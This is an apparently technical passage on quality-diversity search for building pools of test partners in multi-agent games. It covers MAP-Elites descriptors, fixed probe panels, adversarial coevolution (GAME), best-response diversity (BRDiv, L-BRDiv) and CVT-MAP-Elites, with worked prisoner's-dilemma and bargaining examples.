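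A cell can also hold more than one candidate. *Quality Diversity* tested a version of MAP-Elites with a second place in each cell. Any candidate less fit than the elite had a 30 percent chance of taking that place, however low its fitness. The second place was meant to keep more material for later mutations, and on two difficult robot mazes this version made more progress than standard MAP-Elites when both used the robot's final position as the descriptor. It is a weak safeguard for an evaluator, because the second place might preserve the breaker next to the keeper but might equally go to another keeper, and the evaluator could not tell which from the archive.

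### Behavior that changes over time

Most of the descriptors so far are averages over whole games, which discard the order of events. In a 20-round game where players either cooperate or defect, one partner might cooperate for ten rounds and then defect for ten, while another alternates throughout. Both cooperate half the time, so a descriptor for average cooperation puts them in the same cell. An agent that extends more trust after each good round could lose heavily when the first partner starts defecting, but it would never come to trust the alternating partner much.

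Measuring cooperation separately in each half of the game gives values of 1 and 0 for the partner that turns, and 0.5 and 0.5 for the one that alternates. This uses two descriptors instead of one, so a grid with 20 intervals per descriptor grows from 20 cells to 400. Counting how often a partner switches between cooperating and defecting needs only one descriptor. The partner that turns switches at one of 19 opportunities, and the alternating partner at all 19. But a partner that defects for ten rounds and then cooperates also switches once, so the count cannot distinguish it from the partner that cooperates first and then defects.

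Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Diversity for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, address behavior within phases of a game or task. They argue that descriptors computed over a whole trajectory (the sequence of states an agent passes through) miss local changes, especially in long tasks. Their method, MIQD, adds what they call fragment descriptors. If $\phi(s_i)$ records the relevant features of the state at time $i$, such as which of a robot's feet touch the ground, the method first averages these features over a window around each time step $t$ and then smooths the result with a second average:

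$$d_t = \frac{1}{2K+1}\sum_{i=t-K}^{t+K}\phi(s_i), \qquad fd_t = \frac{1}{2K+1}\sum_{i=t-K}^{t+K} d_i.$$

Here $K$ sets the width of the window. In the experiments, a fragment covered 50 time steps.

MIQD uses the fragments to direct the changes it makes to candidates. Like many reinforcement learning methods, it trains a critic, a neural network that estimates how good an action is in a given state. In MIQD, the critic also receives a target fragment descriptor $fd^*$, and it learns from the sum

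$$r(s,u) + I(s,u;fd^*) + \gamma \max_{u'} Q(s',u',fd^*),$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward for the team's joint action $u$ in state $s$, and the last term is the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. The middle term is an extra reward based on mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. It is high when the state and action are closely linked to the target pattern. The algorithm takes teams from the archive, picks a target at random and adjusts the teams toward actions that the critic rates highly. It thus has some guidance about which behavior to aim for, which random mutation lacks.

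Chen and colleagues tested MIQD on four simulated bodies from a standard benchmark: a two-legged "cheetah", a walker, a humanoid and a four-legged "ant". Two agents controlled different joints of each body and shared its reward. The researchers compared MIQD with MAP-Elites and three successors that also use critics, all adapted for teams. MIQD did well on all four bodies in coverage, QD-score and the fitness of the best team. Its lead was clearest on the cheetah, where it beat every other method on all three measures. The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time on the cheetah and the walker. Replacing fragments with whole episodes lowered the QD-score, and removing the mutual-information reward lowered coverage. The paper plots these comparisons as curves and does not list the size of the differences.

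The archive still sorts teams by the proportion of time each foot touches the ground over the entire episode. A body that hops on its left foot for the first half and on its right foot for the second would share a cell with one that alternates feet at every step. MIQD helps the search fill more cells, but it does not stop behaviors with the same overall average from sharing a cell. An evaluator who wants to keep the partner that betrays halfway would have to add measurements of separate phases to the archive's descriptor. The teammates in the experiments were also trained together to move one body, so the results do not show how well MIQD would generate partners for an unfamiliar agent.

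### How descriptors steer the search

The choice of descriptor affects how finished candidates are sorted and also what the search can reach, because elites are the parents of later candidates. Suppose a good bargaining partner would refuse to deal with anyone who has cheated it until they make amends. A mutation might first produce a partner that refuses and never forgives, and so loses many deals. If it has to compete with a more trusting partner, it is discarded, and its forgiving descendant may never appear. A descriptor for how often a partner refuses to deal could keep the unforgiving partner in the archive long enough to produce that descendant. A better descriptor can therefore sometimes help the search find behaviors that the search space allows but the search has not produced.

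In *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity*, Pugh, Soros and colleagues (2015) examined how this influence depends on a property they call alignment. A descriptor is aligned with fitness if finding new behaviors also tends to lead to fitter candidates. If a robot has to reach the exit of a maze, its final position is a strongly aligned descriptor, because a search that keeps finding new final positions will eventually find the exit. *Quality Diversity*, a longer 2016 follow-up, lists two signs of alignment: candidates with the same behavior have similar fitness, and the best attainable fitness changes little between neighboring regions of the grid.

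Evaluators mostly want descriptors without this property. They look for both modest and demanding partners because the two differ, and have no reason to expect that exploring new demands will lead to more skillful bargaining. In the 2015 experiments, unaligned descriptors often slowed the discovery of acceptable solutions, but the maze was fairly easy. The later study tested whether unaligned descriptors would fail altogether on harder mazes.

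It used three mazes with several routes to the exit. The small maze had one main trap around the starting point and a generous time limit. The other two, called gauntlets, joined several difficult mazes together and left no time to recover from a wrong turn. The search measured fitness by straight-line distance to the exit, so a robot in a dead end next to the exit received a high score. One descriptor was the robot's final position. The other, which was unaligned, divided the run into fifths and recorded the direction the robot mostly faced in each (north, east, south or west), giving $4^5 = 1{,}024$ cells. A robot can produce any of these patterns without reaching the exit.

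The researchers compared 15 combinations of algorithm and descriptor, running each 20 times on every maze. They calculated the QD-score on the grid of directions whichever descriptor drove the search, because that was the variety they wanted. The score used the distance a robot would actually have to drive, which was not available to the search.

On the small maze, searches driven by direction generally collected more good robots than those driven by final position. The two did about equally well on the easier gauntlet. On the harder one, searches driven by final position produced better archives, even on the grid of directions. Searches driven only by direction also got less far through both gauntlets than an ordinary optimizer that ignored diversity. Only one of these methods ever reached the exit of the harder gauntlet, and it found just two solutions in 20 runs.

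Full coverage did not guarantee good results either. On the small maze, most MAP-Elites runs driven by direction scored above 950,000 out of a possible 1,024,000, but three scored 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000 even though they had filled every cell. Many of their elites drove around inside the main trap, each in a different pattern. In the worst run, the average elite scored about 411 out of 1,000. An archive of test partners could likewise contain a bargainer for every combination of demand and talkativeness, many of them incompetent.

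Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Searching For Quality Diversity When Diversity Is Unaligned With Quality*, propose driving the search with several descriptors at once. In their MAP-Elites version, each of two descriptors has its own grid. The grids supply equal numbers of parents, and a new candidate can enter either, both or neither. The most consistent method in the maze experiments was a variant of Lehman and Stanley's algorithm that combined final position and direction. It was among the best on all three mazes, although on the hardest its final score was not reliably different from that of the best search driven by position alone. Two-grid MAP-Elites was among the best methods on the small maze.

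The same arrangement could work for bargaining partners. If fitness is a partner's total payoff, the number of deals it closes and its average payoff per deal form an aligned pair, because multiplying them gives the fitness. This pair would be a poor way to catalogue partners, since it mainly records how well each one does. But a second grid built on it could help the search find skilled bargainers, while the evaluator reads only the grid of demands and agreements kept. *Blending Notions of Diversity for MAP-Elites* describes another arrangement, which uses one descriptor to choose parents and a different one to decide which candidates to keep.

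These robots were alone in mazes built to mislead them, so we cannot use the results to predict how large the effect would be in a search for game partners. Designers can still use a practical check from the study. If an ordinary search for fitness regularly finds good solutions, the problem is probably easy enough to solve with an unaligned descriptor alone. If it does not, the designer can try novelty search with a descriptor they believe is aligned. If novelty search does not outperform the search for fitness, the descriptor is not aligned enough to help.

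Auerbach, Iacca and Floreano (2016), in *Gaining Insight into Quality Diversity*, found further evidence that the best descriptor for driving a search may differ from the one used to judge it. In 1,440 runs on four maze tasks, they recorded every robot on four descriptor grids, whichever descriptor the search used, if any. Some searches scored higher on a grid they had not used than searches that had used it. They also counted the cells containing a robot that had reached the exit. This count sometimes ranked the algorithms differently from the QD-score, because robots stuck near the exit still added high fitness to the QD-score. Feiden and Garcke (2023) likewise found the QD-score a poor predictor of whether a MAP-Elites configuration would solve a maze.

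Anyone building a pool of partners could also record extra descriptors in this way as a precaution. The search already runs the games, so adding a second grid that doesn't influence it requires little beyond storage. If that grid shows that the search produced many agreement breakers but the final archive contains none, the designer knows that the main descriptors did not separate them from other partners.

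### What makes a good descriptor

The main test of a descriptor is whether a sensible player would treat partners at its two ends differently. The share of agreements a partner keeps easily passes this test, because a player can deliver first to a partner who keeps agreements but should ask one who breaks them to deliver first. Average message length probably fails, unless the designer has reason to think long messages distract or persuade the tested agent. Canaan and colleagues also suggest asking which measures best capture the differences between individual human players. That would be a natural guide if the pool is meant to stand in for people.

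The designer must also be able to measure the trait accurately enough for the chosen intervals. If a partner keeps 70 percent of its agreements and the search observes 20 of them, the standard error is about 0.10, or two whole intervals on a scale divided into 20. Observing 400 agreements brings it down to about 0.02. Without that many, it makes more sense to use fewer intervals than to sort partners by chance. Many traits that matter, such as whether a partner bluffs, are harder still to measure because the record shows what it did but not what it would have accepted. (Some later methods learn descriptors from data, so the designer need not name every trait.)

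Descriptors that rise and fall together waste cells. In *Exploring open-ended gameplay features with Micro RollerCoaster Tycoon*, Green, Yen and colleagues (2021) used MAP-Elites to design amusement parks in a simplified computer game. In one set of experiments, they sorted parks by the average excitement and average intensity of their attractions. Many cells remained empty even after combining the best parks from 20 runs, because some combinations of the two averages are mathematically impossible. For example, the most intense ride has a value of 50 on both measures, so a park that averages 50 for intensity can contain only that ride and must also average 50 for excitement.

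A descriptor that correlates with another may still be worth keeping. Demanding bargainers may usually reject more offers, but one that demands a lot and then accepts almost anything is bluffing, which makes it a useful test of whether an agent gives in too soon. The designer needs to find out whether the unusual combinations are impossible or only rare.

A partner can easily score high on some measures without showing the behavior they are supposed to capture. It can keep 100 percent of its agreements by promising nothing of value, or count as talkative by repeating one word. Competition within the cell removes such a partner if one that actually shows the behavior has higher fitness, but the designer cannot rely on this. It is safer to weight each agreement by the value of what the partner promised, and to require a minimum number of agreements before a candidate can enter the archive.

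Finally, before the search, the designer should write down how they expect each descriptor to affect the tested agent's behavior. For the share of agreements kept, they might expect the agent to stop delivering first once a partner has cheated it. The evaluator can then compare games against partners that make similar demands but differ in how often they keep agreements. If the agent keeps delivering first to partners that often break agreements, and loses points as a result, the descriptor has exposed a weakness. If the agent treats all of these partners alike and could not have done better by treating them differently, the descriptor has taken up cells that another measure could have used better.

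## When a partner's behavior depends on whom it plays

A search can observe the share of agreements a partner keeps only in games with another player, who affects the result. A bargainer that always keeps agreements with honest counterparts may stop as soon as one of them cheats. Similarly, Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, a web summary of their research, that a defensive strategy in a battle game reacts only if enemy units come close enough. Against an enemy that stays far away, it looks the same as a strategy that does nothing.

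It is therefore more accurate to write the descriptor as $b(x, y)$, the behavior of candidate $x$ when it plays with $y$, than as $b(x)$. Two candidates can have the same value with one co-player and very different values with another. (This may be why the adaptive Hanabi agent misjudged its partners' cells.)

### Three strategies that look the same in self-play

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 points and the cooperator earns nothing. The game lasts ten rounds, and the search has produced three candidates. "Always cooperate" never defects. "Tit-for-tat" cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. "Grim trigger" cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every remaining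 round.

The descriptor is the number of rounds in which a candidate cooperates. None of the three defects first, so in self-play each cooperates in all ten rounds and earns 30 points. They fall in the same cell with the same fitness, so the archive keeps only whichever arrived first.

All candidates now play the same probe partner, a fixed, known agent, so that their descriptors are comparable. This probe defects in round one and cooperates in the other nine, whatever the candidate does. The table also includes a probe that always defects.

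| Candidate | Cooperation in self-play | With a probe that defects only in round one | With a probe that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 10 | 1 | 1 |

When the other player defects only in round one, tit-for-tat defects once, in round two, and then goes back to cooperating. Grim trigger cooperates in round one, before it has observed the defection, and defects in every round after that.

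The difference matters when the tested agent makes mistakes. If the agent defects by accident in round one and cooperates from then on, it earns 29 points with tit-for-tat but only 5 with grim trigger. Without the mistake, it would have earned 30 with either. An evaluator whose archive kept tit-for-tat but not grim trigger would conclude that an early mistake loses the agent one point, although it loses 25 against grim trigger.

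A badly chosen probe can also hide the difference between tit-for-tat and grim trigger. A probe that always defects distinguishes both strategies from "always cooperate", but not from each other. Both cooperate in the first round and defect in every later one, because tit-for-tat returns to cooperation only after its opponent cooperates, which this probe never does.

### A fixed panel of probe partners

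Self-play gives every candidate a different co-player, namely its own copy, so the measurements do not take place under equal conditions. The practical remedy is to choose a panel of probe partners before the search and to measure every candidate against all of them. With probes $p_1, \dots, p_m$, the descriptor becomes a list:

$$b_P(x) = \big(b(x,p_1), \dots, b(x,p_m)\big).$$

Suppose the panel consists of a player that always cooperates, one that defects only in round one, and one that always defects. Tit-for-tat then has the descriptor (10, 9, 1) and grim trigger has (10, 1, 1).

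Averaging these numbers can put very different partners in the same cell. Grim trigger averages 4, the same as a partner that cooperates in four rounds with everybody. Keeping the numbers separate avoids this, but three probes then need a grid of 1,331 cells, since each count can take 11 values. Many of those cells may be impossible to fill. A reasonable compromise is to sort candidates by their behavior with the one or two most revealing probes and store the other results alongside each elite.

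No panel of reasonable size will distinguish all partners. For example, one partner might defect only after two defections in a row, while another ignores a first defection but defects in every round after a second. With the three probes above, both have the descriptor (10, 10, 2). A fourth probe that defects in the first two rounds and then cooperates would tell them apart, because the first partner cooperates with it nine times and the second only twice. However, the designer has to think of this probe, as they would a descriptor.

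An archive's descriptors are therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also describes the panel. For example, a report that a partner cooperates 90 percent of the time is incomplete unless it adds that the other player defects once, in the first round. A full description includes each probe's code or trained weights, the number of games and the random seeds. Evaluators also do better to leave the tested agent off the panel. Otherwise the partners' cells may change whenever developers retrain the agent, and results for two agents will refer to different grids.

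*JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for research on cooperation with unfamiliar teammates, provides a published panel of fixed teammates for the cooperative games Hanabi, Overcooked (in which players prepare and deliver dishes), and Level-Based Foraging (in which they collect food on a grid). Some of the teammates follow handwritten rules, others were trained with several algorithms, and some of those for Overcooked and Level-Based Foraging are based on recordings of human play. The library uses them to evaluate finished agents, but a designer could also use such teammates as probes.

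### GAME: improving two sides in turn

In competitive games, a fixed panel creates another problem if the search also uses it to calculate fitness. A candidate may score well only because the panel plays badly, and a long search tends to find candidates that exploit the panel's particular weaknesses. Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites (GAME), which alternates between improving each side of a contest.

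In a game between two sides, Red and Blue, the algorithm starts with a set of random Blue strategies as fixed opponents and gives each its own archive. It then repeatedly picks one of these opponents, creates a new Red candidate from existing Red elites, and plays the two against each other. Because the candidate's fitness and descriptor both depend on the opponent, it can enter only that opponent's archive, where it competes for a cell only with Red candidates that played the same opponent.

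After a set number of games, the algorithm pools the Red elites from all the archives, clusters them by behavior and takes the fittest from each cluster. These become the fixed opponents for Blue's turn. They first play the previous Blue opponents, so that Blue's new archives do not start empty. The sides then keep alternating. In most experiments, the descriptor comes from a vision model that converts video frames of each contest into numbers.

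Anne and colleagues compared GAME with one-sided searches in two games. In the first, two simulated soft robots compete to stay closer to the center of an arena. The one-sided search used random opponents and reached slightly higher coverage than GAME (a median of 42.5 percent against 38.8 over three runs), but its best robots did significantly worse in a tournament. Many of them were slow. A robot can beat an opponent that barely moves by getting only a little closer to the center, so greater speed doesn't increase its fitness.

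The other comparison used decks for the card game Hearthstone. A one-sided MAP-Elites search optimized decks to beat a single starter deck, with the same number of evaluations per side as GAME. It covered 62 to 72 percent of the grid, while GAME covered 27 to 38 percent. In direct comparison, GAME's decks still won significantly more often in 7 of 10 cases, with no significant difference in the other three. GAME's coverage was low because it divided its 1,000 cells among 50 opponents, leaving 20 per opponent, and because similar decks could occupy cells in several archives.

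The descriptors here were the mean and spread of the card costs in a deck. These are the same against any opponent, so a candidate can sometimes be described without playing a game. The authors acknowledge the disadvantage that such descriptors don't capture how the deck is played.

### Sorting candidates by whom they beat

When GAME pools its elites, it compares behaviors recorded against different opponents. A candidate may look aggressive only because its opponent ran away. Elites that faced weak opponents also have an unfair advantage when the algorithm picks the fittest in each cluster. In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (January 2026), Anne, Syrkis and colleagues tested a different way to choose the next opponents. They changed only this selection step and kept the visual descriptors within each archive.

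In the "Ranking" method, every elite plays all the fixed opponents from the previous turn, and its new descriptor records only the order of its results. For example, if an elite scores 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5 against four opponents, its descriptor records that it did best against the first, then the second, the fourth and the third. For clustering, the method converts this order into evenly spaced numbers from −1 to 1. Elites with similar orders form a cluster, and the elite with the highest average score represents the cluster.

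An elite that scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6 has the same order as the first elite, so it competes with that elite and wins because it is stronger. A candidate that does best against the third opponent has a different order and probably lands in another cluster. The idea comes from earlier research on training environments for robots, which counted a new environment as different if it changed the ranking of the agents.

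The researchers compared this with three alternatives. "Behavior" is GAME's original method, which selects by visual descriptor. "Random" picks elites at random. "Pareto" uses multi-objective optimization, treating the result against each opponent as a separate goal.

### Six measures for a set of opponents

Ordinary coverage and the QD-score are hard to interpret in a contest, because high fitness may reflect a weak opponent and variety in the recorded behavior may come entirely from the opponent. Anne and colleagues therefore propose six measures calculated from a final tournament. Every set of candidates plays the same large pool of opponents, so differences between sets cannot come from easier opponents. The two sides' scores each run from 0 to 1 and add up to 1, and a score above 0.5 is a win.

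| Measure | Value for a set of candidates |
|---|---|
| Win rate | The highest share of opponents that any one candidate beats |
| Elo score | The best position of any candidate in a chess-style rating, which gives more credit for beating strong opponents |
| Robustness | The best worst-case score: each candidate's lowest score, then the highest of these |
| Coverage | The share of ranking clusters in which the set has at least one candidate |
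| Expertise | The worst-case best counter: the highest score any candidate achieves against each opponent, then the lowest of these |
| Adversarial QD-score | The smallest number of opponents needed for every candidate to lose at least once |

Robustness and expertise use the same scores but take the minimum and maximum in opposite orders. If $A$ is the set of candidates, $O$ the pool of opponents and $f(x,y)$ the score of $x$ against $y$, then

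$$\text{Robustness}(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,\min_{y \in O} f(x,y), \qquad \text{Expertise}(A) = \min_{y \in O}\,\max_{x \in A} f(x,y).$$

Suppose a set has two candidates. The first scores 0.9 against one opponent and 0.2 against another, and the second scores 0.3 and 0.8 against the same two opponents. Each candidate does badly against one opponent, so robustness is only 0.3. But the set contains a good reply to each opponent, so expertise is 0.8. The win rate is 50 percent, and the adversarial QD-score is 2 because it takes both opponents to defeat both candidates.

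For an evaluator who wants difficult test partners, expertise is probably the most useful of the six measures. A high value means that for every agent in the opposing pool, the set contains at least one partner that is hard for that agent. If expertise falls below 0.5, at least one opponent beats every partner in the set. Robustness matters more to someone who must field one agent against unknown opponents.

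### What the tournament study found

The study used three games. In Pong, two paddles return a ball. In Cat-and-mouse, the cat moves twice as fast as the mouse but cannot turn sharply, and it has five seconds to catch the mouse. In Pursuers-and-evaders, two agents chase two others around an obstacle in a closed arena. Small neural networks controlled all the players.

The researchers ran each of the four selection methods 20 times on every game, with 1.5 million evaluations per run. Ranking and Pareto used a third of their evaluations for tournaments to select opponents, so the researchers gave Behavior and Random more search evaluations to keep the totals equal. The table shows median results for the chasing side in two of the games.

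| Selection method | Cat: expertise | Cat: coverage | Pursuers: expertise | Pursuers: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 0.81 | 58% | 0.58 | 52% |
| Pareto | 0.60 | 56% | 0.48 | 44% |
| Behavior | 0.47 | 48% | 0.49 | 54% |
| Random | 0.48 | 55% | 0.49 | 55% |

A cat's score depends on how quickly it catches the mouse, and 0.81 corresponds to about 1.9 seconds. So in a typical run with Ranking, the set contained a cat that could catch even the most difficult mouse in the tournament within about two seconds. With Behavior or Random, at least one mouse escaped every cat in the set.

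This is the largest gap in the study. For the mouse, expertise was 0.55 with Ranking, 0.53 with Behavior and 0.54 with Random. In Pong it was 0.50 for every method, because it was easy to find a player that forces a draw and hard to find a better one. The pursuers' result also varied a lot between runs, with the middle half of runs falling between 0.49 and 0.76.

Higher coverage did not mean better counter-strategies. For the pursuers, Random had the highest coverage but did worse than Ranking on expertise. A candidate can add to coverage even if it loses to nearly everyone, provided it loses in an unusual order, so an evaluator could fill many clusters without finding a single difficult partner.

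Ranking might have had an unfair advantage because it also selected the candidates for the final tournament. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison, using Ranking to select the finalists for all four methods. The trends were similar, which suggests that better opponents during the search account for most of the improvement.

Selection by behavior did no better overall than random selection. Anne and colleagues conclude that variety in behavior observed in a single contest does not carry over to other opponents. However, the visual descriptor may miss what matters in these games, or it may fail because Behavior compares elites that played different opponents. The experiment does not separate these two causes. Recording every elite's behavior against the same 50 opponents would have helped, but the study did not do this. Its results therefore do not count against behavioral descriptors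 that a designer measures on a fixed panel of opponents.

The games were also simple. It took at most about three opponents to defeat every candidate in a typical set of 50, so there were few fundamentally different challenges to find. It is unclear whether Ranking would do as well with larger networks and richer games.

The number of games is a more immediate obstacle. Each selection tournament pits 1,000 elites against 50 opponents, for 50,000 games, and the search reuses only 2,500 of the results. If a game took one minute, as it might with slower partners, playing all the games one after another would take about 35 days. The authors suspect that a much smaller tournament would do, but did not test this.

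### Partners that call for different responses

In ad hoc teamwork, an agent must cooperate with teammates it has never met. Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, argue that two partners differ in a useful way only if they call for different best responses. A best response is the strategy that earns the highest score with a given partner. Research on ad hoc teamwork usually generates teammates for training, but the same reasoning applies to test partners.

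Suppose two players score when they meet at a landmark. One partner walks straight to landmark A, and another takes a long detour to reach it. Their paths differ, but an agent that goes to A does well with both. Rahman and colleagues call such differences superficial. A partner that walks to landmark B is different by their definition, because an agent that goes to A would fail with it.

Their method, BRDiv, trains a set of $K$ partners together with a best response to each. It records the scores in a cross-play matrix, where $C_{ij}$ is the score of partner $i$ with the best response to partner $j$. Training then maximizes

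$$\sum_i C_{ii} + \sum_{i \neq j}\Big[(C_{ii} - C_{ij}) + (C_{ii} - C_{ji})\Big].$$

The first sum rewards partners that do well with their own best response. The second rewards sets in which a response meant for one partner fails with the others. If meeting earns one point, the value is 2 for a set of two partners that both go to A, and 6 if one goes to A and the other to B.

Rahman and colleagues trained agents with partners generated by BRDiv and by other methods, then paired the agents with unfamiliar partners. In a corner-meeting game and in Level-Based Foraging, agents trained with BRDiv's partners did better overall than agents trained with partners from methods that maximize differences in actions or paths. In a cooking game, they did worse than agents trained with the alternatives when paired with handwritten partners that could handle only part of the task. BRDiv favors partners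 that play well with their best response, so training with them does little to prepare an agent for clumsy teammates. A test pool of these partners would also reveal little about how an agent handles such teammates.

The formula can also leave out competent partners. Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, give an example with four corners:

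| Partner goes to | Agent goes to A | Agent goes to B | Agent goes to C | Agent goes to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

Each partner calls for a different response, so a complete set needs all four. But the formula above gives this set a value of only 156. A set with two partners that go to A and two that go to B reaches 200, although half of it is redundant. The complete set gets a lower value because C and D still score a fairly high 6 with responses meant for A or B, which the formula counts as a lack of diversity.

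The 2023 method, L-BRDiv, replaces the fixed reward for failure with a condition. Every partner must do at least slightly better with its own best response than with any other response in the set, and each response must do better with its own partner than with the others. Corners C and D satisfy this condition because 8 is more than 6, whereas a duplicate of A does not. In the experiments, L-BRDiv found all four corners and BRDiv did not. In Level-Based Foraging, L-BRDiv found four or five of the six possible orders for collecting three objects, more than the methods it was compared with.

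Rewarding failure between mismatched players can also teach a partner to cooperate with its intended teammate and deliberately ruin the game for everyone else. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) explain in *ROTATE* that requiring a good score with a best response does not prevent this, because a partner can play well in situations that its best response leads to and sabotage the game in all others. Their method therefore also requires partners to be competent in the situations that arise with other agents during training.

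Researchers disagree about whether to exclude saboteurs. Wang and colleagues consider them unlikely teammates and think little can be learned from them. Rahman, Cui and Stone would keep them in principle, because real teammates might behave that way. For an evaluator, the choice depends on the purpose of the test. Saboteurs don't belong in a test of ordinary teamwork, since a low score with one may provide little information about the tested agent. They could be useful for testing how quickly an agent recognizes that cooperation is hopeless.

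BRDiv is still used. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes populations of ten partners trained with it, with more weight on success with the intended teammate than on failure with each of the others.

### Equal scores can hide different behavior

Comparing partners by their best responses can understate some differences that a probe panel reveals. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the best response to both tit-for-tat and grim trigger is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, which earns 32 points against either. Judged by that score, the two partners differ only superficially, yet an early mistake loses 1 point against tit-for-tat and 25 against grim trigger. (BRDiv assumes that teammates share one score, so this example borrows only its idea of diversity.) Evaluators rarely test agents that play perfectly, so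 they may want to know how a partner responds to imperfect play.

Best responses are also difficult to find. The usual approach is to train a new agent with one partner and treat its score as the best possible. *JaxAHT*'s experiments show that this often underestimates the best achievable score. For most partners, the library therefore also tries the responses trained for all the other partners and takes the highest score. If training fails to find the best response to a partner, the evaluator may wrongly conclude that two partners call for the same response.

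Even with perfect estimates, scores cannot distinguish partners that harm agents equally but in different ways. Suppose one bargaining partner lies about the quality of its goods and another makes threats. Any agent that deals with either ends up with 2 points, while an agent that walks away keeps 3. Because both partners produce the same scores with every agent and have the same best response, walking away, ranking would give them the same descriptor and BRDiv would gain nothing from including both. But believing lies and giving in to threats are different weaknesses, and an agent's developers would need to fix them differently.

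To keep both partners, the designer has to record their behavior as well as its effect on scores. For example, the search could count false statements and threats in games with the probe panel and use these counts as descriptors. Scores would then help identify which of the resulting partners are difficult for the tested agent. *JaxAHT* similarly checks the variety of its teammates using both their cross-play scores and numerical summaries of their recorded behavior.

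## Other search algorithms and descriptors learned from data

A panel of three probe partners gives three measures of cooperation, and counting lies and threats with each probe adds six more. Dividing each of these nine descriptors into five intervals makes almost two million cells, more than most searches could fill. Researchers have changed MAP-Elites to handle many descriptors, search faster, and work without hand-chosen descriptors.

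### Long descriptors and a fixed number of regions

Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016), in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites Algorithm*, let the designer set the number of cells directly. Before the search, their algorithm, CVT-MAP-Elites, scatters many random points over the descriptor space and groups them into $k$ clusters. The middle of each cluster becomes the center $z_i$ of a region, and a candidate belongs to the region with the nearest center:

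$$\text{region}(x) = \arg\min_i \lVert b(x) - z_i \rVert.$$

The rest of the loop is the same as in MAP-Elites. The researchers compared the two on a simulated six-legged robot, using 10,000 regions for the new algorithm. The shortest descriptor recorded how long each leg touched the ground, and the longer ones listed settings of the robot's controller. The table shows the median speed of the fastest gait over 20 runs, in meters per second.

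| Numbers in the descriptor | Cells in the grid | Speed with the grid | Speed with 10,000 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15,625 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 12 | 531,441 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 24 | 16,777,216 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 36 | Too many to store | – | 0.44 |

The large grids do worse because so few candidates compete for each cell. The advantage of fewer regions depends on the task, though. In a maze where the descriptor was the robot's path, the best robots did about equally well with CVT-MAP-Elites and with the grid. But CVT-MAP-Elites could use paths of 500 positions (1,000 numbers), while the grid ran out of memory somewhere between 20 and 50 numbers.

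Large regions also group more partners together. Suppose the descriptor lists whether a partner cooperated in each of 20 rounds. There are 1,048,576 possible lists, so 1,000 regions would each cover about a thousand of them. A partner that always cooperates and one that defects only in the last round would probably share a region, because their lists differ in just one entry. The designer could give the last round more weight in the distance, but would have to suspect in advance that it matters.

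CVT-MAP-Elites also needs random points that resemble possible behavior. For the maze, Vassiliades and colleagues generated only paths that the robot could travel at its top speed. If the limits of the behavior space are unknown, they advise against the method and suggest algorithms that compare candidates with one another instead of with fixed centers.

### Archives without cells

Lehman and Stanley's novelty search with local competition judges each candidate against its nearest neighbors. It adds a candidate to its archive when the candidate is different enough from those already there.

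Someone still has to decide how different a candidate must be to count as new. *Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) describes a common rule that sets a minimum distance. A candidate farther than this from its nearest neighbor enters the archive. A closer candidate replaces that neighbor only if it has both higher fitness and higher novelty. The right distance varies between tasks and is hard to tune.

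Their own algorithm drops the threshold. It gives each candidate a score equal to its average distance from the $k$ nearest candidates that are fitter than it is:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{y \in K(x)} \lVert b(x) - b(y) \rVert,$$

where $K(x)$ is the set of those fitter neighbors. The fittest candidate of all has none, so its score is infinite. After each round, the algorithm keeps a fixed number of candidates with the highest scores. With $k = 1$ and room for three, it would sort the six bargainers from the first worked example as follows.

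| Share demanded | Fitness | Nearest fitter bargainer | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 8 | None | Infinite | Yes |
| 0.60 | 7 | 0.55 | 0.05 | No |
| 0.30 | 6 | 0.55 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 0.15 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.15 | Yes |
| 0.65 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.05 | No |
| 0.10 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | No |

These are the same three bargainers that the grid kept, selected here without any cell boundaries. But a seventh bargainer that demands 0.95 and earns nothing would score 0.30 and replace the one that demands 0.15. An evaluator who needs competent partners must therefore still set a minimum fitness.

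Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues ran each test ten times. Dominated Novelty Search significantly outperformed MAP-Elites on a two-legged walker and on a four-legged robot among obstacles, where some grid cells are unreachable. Without the obstacles, the two methods did about equally well. In mazes, Dominated Novelty Search beat MAP-Elites at every descriptor length tested. The researchers present the method as free of bounds and hard-to-tune parameters, but the designer still chooses $k$, the population size and the descriptors.

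### Mutations that adapt to the search

Standard MAP-Elites mutates a list of numbers by adding random noise of a fixed size to each. The search can be very slow if the descriptor depends on many of these numbers at once. For example, if the descriptor is the average of 100 parameters, noise with a standard deviation of 1 on each shifts it by only about 0.1, because most increases and decreases cancel out. Many parameters need to move in the same direction for a copy's descriptor to end up far from its parent's.

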